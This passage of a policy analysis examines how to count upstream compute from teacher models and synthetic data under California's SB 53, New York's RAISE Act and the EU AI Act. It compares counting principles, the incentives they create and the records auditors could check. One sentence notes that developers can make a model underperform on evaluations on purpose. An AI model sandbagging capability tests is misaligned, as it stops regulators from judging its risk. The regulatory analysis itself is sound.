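At its original size, the student is below 10^26 operations on every count in the table, so it isn't a frontier model in California or New York. If every compute figure were ten times larger, training the teacher would take 4.8 × 10^26 operations, writing the data 8 × 10^25 and training the student 7.5 × 10^25.

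The count is the same under SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. It includes the compute used to generate the student model's data only if "trained using" is read broadly.

| Rule or reading | Operations counted | Is the student a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, narrow reading | 7.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same laws, wide reading | 1.55 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Wide reading, but ignoring discarded text | 1.15 × 10^26 | Yes |
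| Narrow reading, if the student starts from the teacher's pruned weights | 5.55 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Wide reading, if the student starts from the teacher's pruned weights | 6.35 × 10^26 | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first signed in December 2025 | No sum needed, because the teacher is a frontier model | Yes, if its capabilities are similar to the teacher's |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, never in force | 7.5 × 10^25 | The run would be too small to report |
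| Full ancestry | 6.35 × 10^26 | Yes |

If the student starts from random weights, whether it is a frontier model in California depends on the meaning of "trained using". Publishing the data wouldn't change this, because SB 53 has no exemption for public data. If the student starts from the teacher's pruned weights, it is a frontier model under both readings.

A company that trained the teacher itself is already a frontier developer on either reading. If it instead paid to use another firm's teacher, the student's total on the wide reading is still 1.55 × 10^26 operations. But the company could argue that it "has used" only the 7.5 × 10^25 operations of its own training run, because the teacher ran on the other firm's chips. On that argument, the company wouldn't be a frontier developer even though its student is a frontier model.

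For a student with these proportions, the choice of rule can matter at one threshold at most, because the widest count is only about 8.5 times the narrowest, while the American threshold is ten times the EU's. At the larger size, the final run alone is 7.5 times the EU threshold, so the student has systemic risk in the EU whether or not its data is public.

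## Arguments for counting more or less upstream compute

The different rules reflect three principles for deciding what belongs in a model's training compute. A regulator can count every computation that causally contributed to the model, only the compute used for the purpose of enhancing it, or only the compute that updated its weights. For the hypothetical 50-billion-parameter student model described above, the widest count is about 8.5 times the narrowest.

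### Three principles for drawing the boundary

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes the widest count. He counts everything in an output's "compute causal graph", meaning all the digital computations that could have changed that output if their results had been different. If it is unclear whether a computation belongs, he includes it. A model's training compute then covers data preparation as well as training, plus the training compute of any other AI model that supplied some of the data. For a distilled model, Aguirre adds the teacher's training compute to the student's.

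Counting upstream compute without a cutoff would eventually include every earlier model. Aguirre stops counting wherever a person has significantly changed the input. A web page that a person wrote therefore adds no compute, and if people choose one of several trained models, the rejected ones don't count. The Commission's exclusion for lessons learned by humans works similarly. Both cutoffs exclude less compute as developers automate research and people make fewer of these choices. It is also unclear how much editing is "significant".

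Each computation appears in the causal graph once, so it is counted only once within one model's total. This holds without a special rule even when several merged models share a base, or when there is a loop like the one between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But the total is hard to calculate. A developer that trains on web pages would have to know which pages models wrote and how much compute went into those models. Aguirre's approximations cover simple cases, such as a network trained on human-written data, but not a web crawl of mixed origin.

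Aguirre wants this count to support both reporting and hard limits. In the essay's example, companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency, and could not exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A narrow count would let developers evade such a cap by moving work into models that the count excludes.

Recital 111 of the AI Act is narrower because it counts computation only if it was intended to enhance the model. A teacher's training therefore counts if the developer built the teacher only to improve this student, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro's specialists, but not if the teacher is a product that the developer later used for teaching. This is more sensible than leaving out every teacher, but it makes the total depend on a company's plans. It also leaves out reused data. If a developer generates a corpus for one model and later trains another model on it, the compute used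 to generate the corpus doesn't count toward the later model, because the developer didn't generate it for that purpose. The European Commission's general rule would include this compute, because it counts any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, whatever its original purpose.

Even a single training run's purpose can be hard to establish. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training meant to make a model safer, because it can also improve capabilities and the two effects are difficult to separate. Otherwise, a developer can usually calculate a purpose-based count from records of its own jobs, if it noted what each job was for. Under this count, the compute used to generate a corpus for several models counts in full toward each model.

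Erben and colleagues favour a count based on weight updates. They would include computation that directly updates the final model's weights or that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude computation that generates data a developer could equally use to train a different model.

Their worked example is the stage that taught Tülu 405B to prefer better answers. Several models answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. None of that compute counts, because developers could use the pairs to train any model. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated the probability of each answer. Those probabilities are useful only for training Tülu, so the compute used to calculate them counts.

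The reusability test gives an odd result for distillation. Erben and colleagues include the compute of a teacher that supplies probabilities because, they argue, other developers can't easily reuse its outputs. But the OLMo-2 researchers stored one teacher's probabilities and used them to train student models of three sizes. Applied strictly, the test would exclude that teacher's compute, even though the students learned directly from its probabilities.

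This count is the easiest to calculate, because most of it comes from the developer's own training runs. Double counting arises only when a developer combines existing models. For merged models that share a base, Erben and colleagues count the base once. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the largest model's compute, giving 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

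| Compute | Causal contribution | Intended enhancement | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training another company's base checkpoint | Counts | Arguable | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic text | Counts | Counts | Left out if other models could use the text |
| Writing the AI-generated pages in a web crawl | Counts, unless people changed them significantly | Left out | Left out |
| Training a teacher that is also a product | Counts | Left out | Left out |
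| Training a teacher for this student alone | Counts | Counts | Left out |
| Scoring the student's own attempts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Trial runs that people rejected | Left out | Arguable | Left out |

### Upstream compute as a predictor of capability

A compute threshold is useful only if compute tracks what a model can do. Even for ordinary training, the link to risk is indirect. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. Upstream compute adds another step, because it often affects the model only through the data or scores it produces.

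In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that thresholds for cumulative compute lacked an empirical basis because the known scaling laws, which relate compute to loss, described pre-training. They added that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. They were writing mainly about post-training, not about synthetic data or teacher models.

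Parts of this argument are out of date. Later training stages are no longer always small. Cursor says about three-quarters of Composer 2's compute came after the base model. Busbridge and colleagues have since published a scaling law for distillation, but it doesn't support simply adding the teacher's compute to the student's, because past a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student.

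Experiments from 2026 also suggest that upstream compute is a poor predictor of capability. Neither Lu and Liu's largest teacher nor the compute-intensive REWIRE corpus produced better models than alternatives that used less compute. An extra upstream operation is therefore a weaker sign of capability than an extra pre-training operation.

Leaving out upstream compute can be just as misleading. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned small models on high-quality synthetic data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a standard test of mathematical reasoning, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Previously, reaching 80% had required a model with about 34 billion parameters. These gains were on a single benchmark, and smaller models still seem to lack the flexibility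 to reason across subjects.

Counting the extra operations doesn't reliably make the total reflect a model's performance. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 1% of that compute. If the fine-tuning is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the model performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its total is only 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

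A regulator couldn't easily weight upstream compute by its effect either. Erben and colleagues argue that even a developer that knows exactly how much compute went into a teacher or reward model would struggle to determine how much that compute improved the data. If the developer could measure the improvement in the released model, it would still have no reliable way to convert that improvement into a number of operations.

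CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a think-tank paper, argues more broadly that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and smaller specialised models advance. This is a prediction, and it applies however the regulator counts compute. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is consistent with it, since its base model matches V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters.

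A better reason to count upstream compute is that compute also indicates a developer's financial resources. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so a threshold at that level exempts the smallest developers. A company that spends another $7 million generating private data has the same resources as one that spends it on a longer training run. This supports counting upstream compute that the developer paid for, but not the compute used to train another company's model, which doesn't indicate the developer's own resources.

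### Incentives created by the boundary

Any rule that excludes some compute gives developers a reason to shift work into the excluded category. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages designs that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count. If training a teacher doesn't count, a developer can put more compute into the teacher and less into the student. If the compute used to generate public data is exempt, the developer can publish its synthetic data. If auxiliary models are exempt, it can train a larger reward model.

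Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds difficult to circumvent because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. That argument doesn't cover a developer that uses the same amount of compute but moves some of it into a category that doesn't count toward the threshold.

Moving the compute has drawbacks, however. The developer still has to run the teacher for the student, and the EU counts that compute. If the developer needs only one student and has no teacher yet, Busbridge and colleagues' results favour training the student directly. A developer near the threshold might still accept some inefficiency. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, wasting a fifth of the compute costs $1.4 million, which could be less than the cost of complying with the duties it would otherwise face.

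Publishing data is less worrying than hiding compute, since other developers can use the data and outsiders can inspect it. But it still lowers a model's compute total without changing the model's capabilities. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the exemption to data that the provider collected from others, since the provider often can't trace the origin of that data.

A wide boundary burdens small developers that build on large models. Suppose a start-up uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The start-up adds only 1/40,000 of the base model's compute, but the total is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A wide boundary can also discourage useful techniques, such as model merging. Erben and colleagues point out that when a developer merges two independently trained models, the compute adds up but the capabilities don't rise in proportion.

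One solution is to calculate a model's total training compute separately from deciding who has duties, as the Commission does with its one-third test for downstream modifiers. The start-up is far below that threshold.

The one-third test protects only companies that modify a model. If the start-up trained a new model from random weights on the large model's answers, it would be the new model's provider from the start, and a causal count would include all 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model. A regulator that adopted a causal count would therefore need another exemption, such as one for companies below a certain revenue.

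A wide count also gives regulators more models to examine. Erben and colleagues projected that anywhere from 25 to about 2,000 models could be above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator could combine a higher threshold with a wide count to keep the number of models manageable and remove much of the incentive to move work upstream.

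### Records that would let outsiders check the count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that compute rules in the EU and the United States rely on figures that developers report themselves. Regulators have no independent technical way to check whether the figures are accurate, whether developers have disclosed every relevant run, or whether they have used distillation to get around a threshold.

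The provider's own estimate is the starting point. EU providers generally have to document training compute, training time and energy use, and the AI Office can request this documentation. Erben and colleagues would require one estimate based on the model's architecture and another based on the hardware, and would treat a more than tenfold difference between them as evidence of non-compliance. A twofold difference can have innocent causes. The hardware estimate is especially useful for upstream compute because it covers everything run on the chips. If it is far above the architecture-based estimate for the final run, the provider may have left out data generation. However, a provider that falsified both estimates consistently would pass this check.

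According to the European Commission, the AI Act exempts open-source providers from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless their models have systemic risk. A provider that releases its weights openly and estimates its total training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have no technical documentation for the AI Office to compare with that figure. Under the guidelines, the provider should still record the assumptions behind its estimate.

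Open-source providers have to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's template for this summary covers synthetic data and the models that generated it, so an outsider can learn that a generator or teacher model existed. The summary doesn't give the compute used to run that model. It also covers only content used for training, so it omits rejected samples, even though the compute used to generate them counts. For models released before 2 August 2025, providers can leave out information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they disclose and justify the omission.

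For billing, cloud companies record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and in what configuration, and a developer can't easily alter these records. Erben and colleagues explain that the records give an upper limit on the size of a training run, and that tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggest that a customer is training a model. Synthetic data generation is harder to recognise because, like answering customers' questions, it can run on small, scattered groups of chips.

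The amount of compute is also uncertain if the cloud company doesn't know what the chips were doing. Ten million H100 GPU-hours come to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips run at half of peak speed, as the Commission assumes for training. They come to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips run at 4% of peak, as estimated above for writing the REWIRE corpus.

The records may also be hard to get. A developer can split its work among several cloud companies or belong to the same group as its cloud provider. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities access to cloud companies' data.

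Dataset and checkpoint histories are the best way to link upstream work to a particular model. A checkpoint's history lists the weights it started from, so an auditor can add up the training runs behind it and count each one once. A dataset's history can list the model that generated the data, the number of tokens that model processed and generated, and the share of its output the developer kept. An auditor who knows the model's size can then calculate the compute used to generate the data. But a history may name another company's closed model without giving its size, and an auditor can't tell from the history alone whether the developer left something out.

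Erben and colleagues suggest that auditors also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A distilled student could stand out in this way even if its provider had reported honestly, so an unusual result doesn't prove that a report is false. Employees may know about work that the records omit, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers.

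### Legal powers when a model is below the threshold

In the EU, a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has the extra duties, even if its total training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that trains its own model currently has to notify the Commission only if the model meets that compute threshold. The provider of a highly capable distilled model below the threshold could therefore have these duties without having to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model on its own.

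The Commission can then designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel set up under the AI Act. The criteria include compute, benchmark results and how widely people use the model. The duties apply once the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

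Designation avoids the problem of attributing compute, because the Commission can test what a student model can do without tracing which models it was derived from. But evaluators can measure capabilities only after training, the results depend on how they phrase the questions, and Erben and colleagues warn that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a student that matches last year's best model may no longer qualify.

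The Commission can use information requests to find models that might need designation. It can also evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce its risks, or order a recall. According to Mätzler, the first formal requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. A provider just below the threshold should therefore be ready to explain how it counted the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data.

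California and New York have no equivalent procedure for designating a model. Their $500 million revenue threshold doesn't replace one, because it only adds duties for companies that are already frontier developers. If revenue were the main test, the law would cover a large company however it divided compute between teacher and student, but it would miss a small company with a very capable distilled model. A capability test would cover both. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users. The EU already uses this measure for online platforms, and its strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users. However, regulators would know how many users a model has only after its release.
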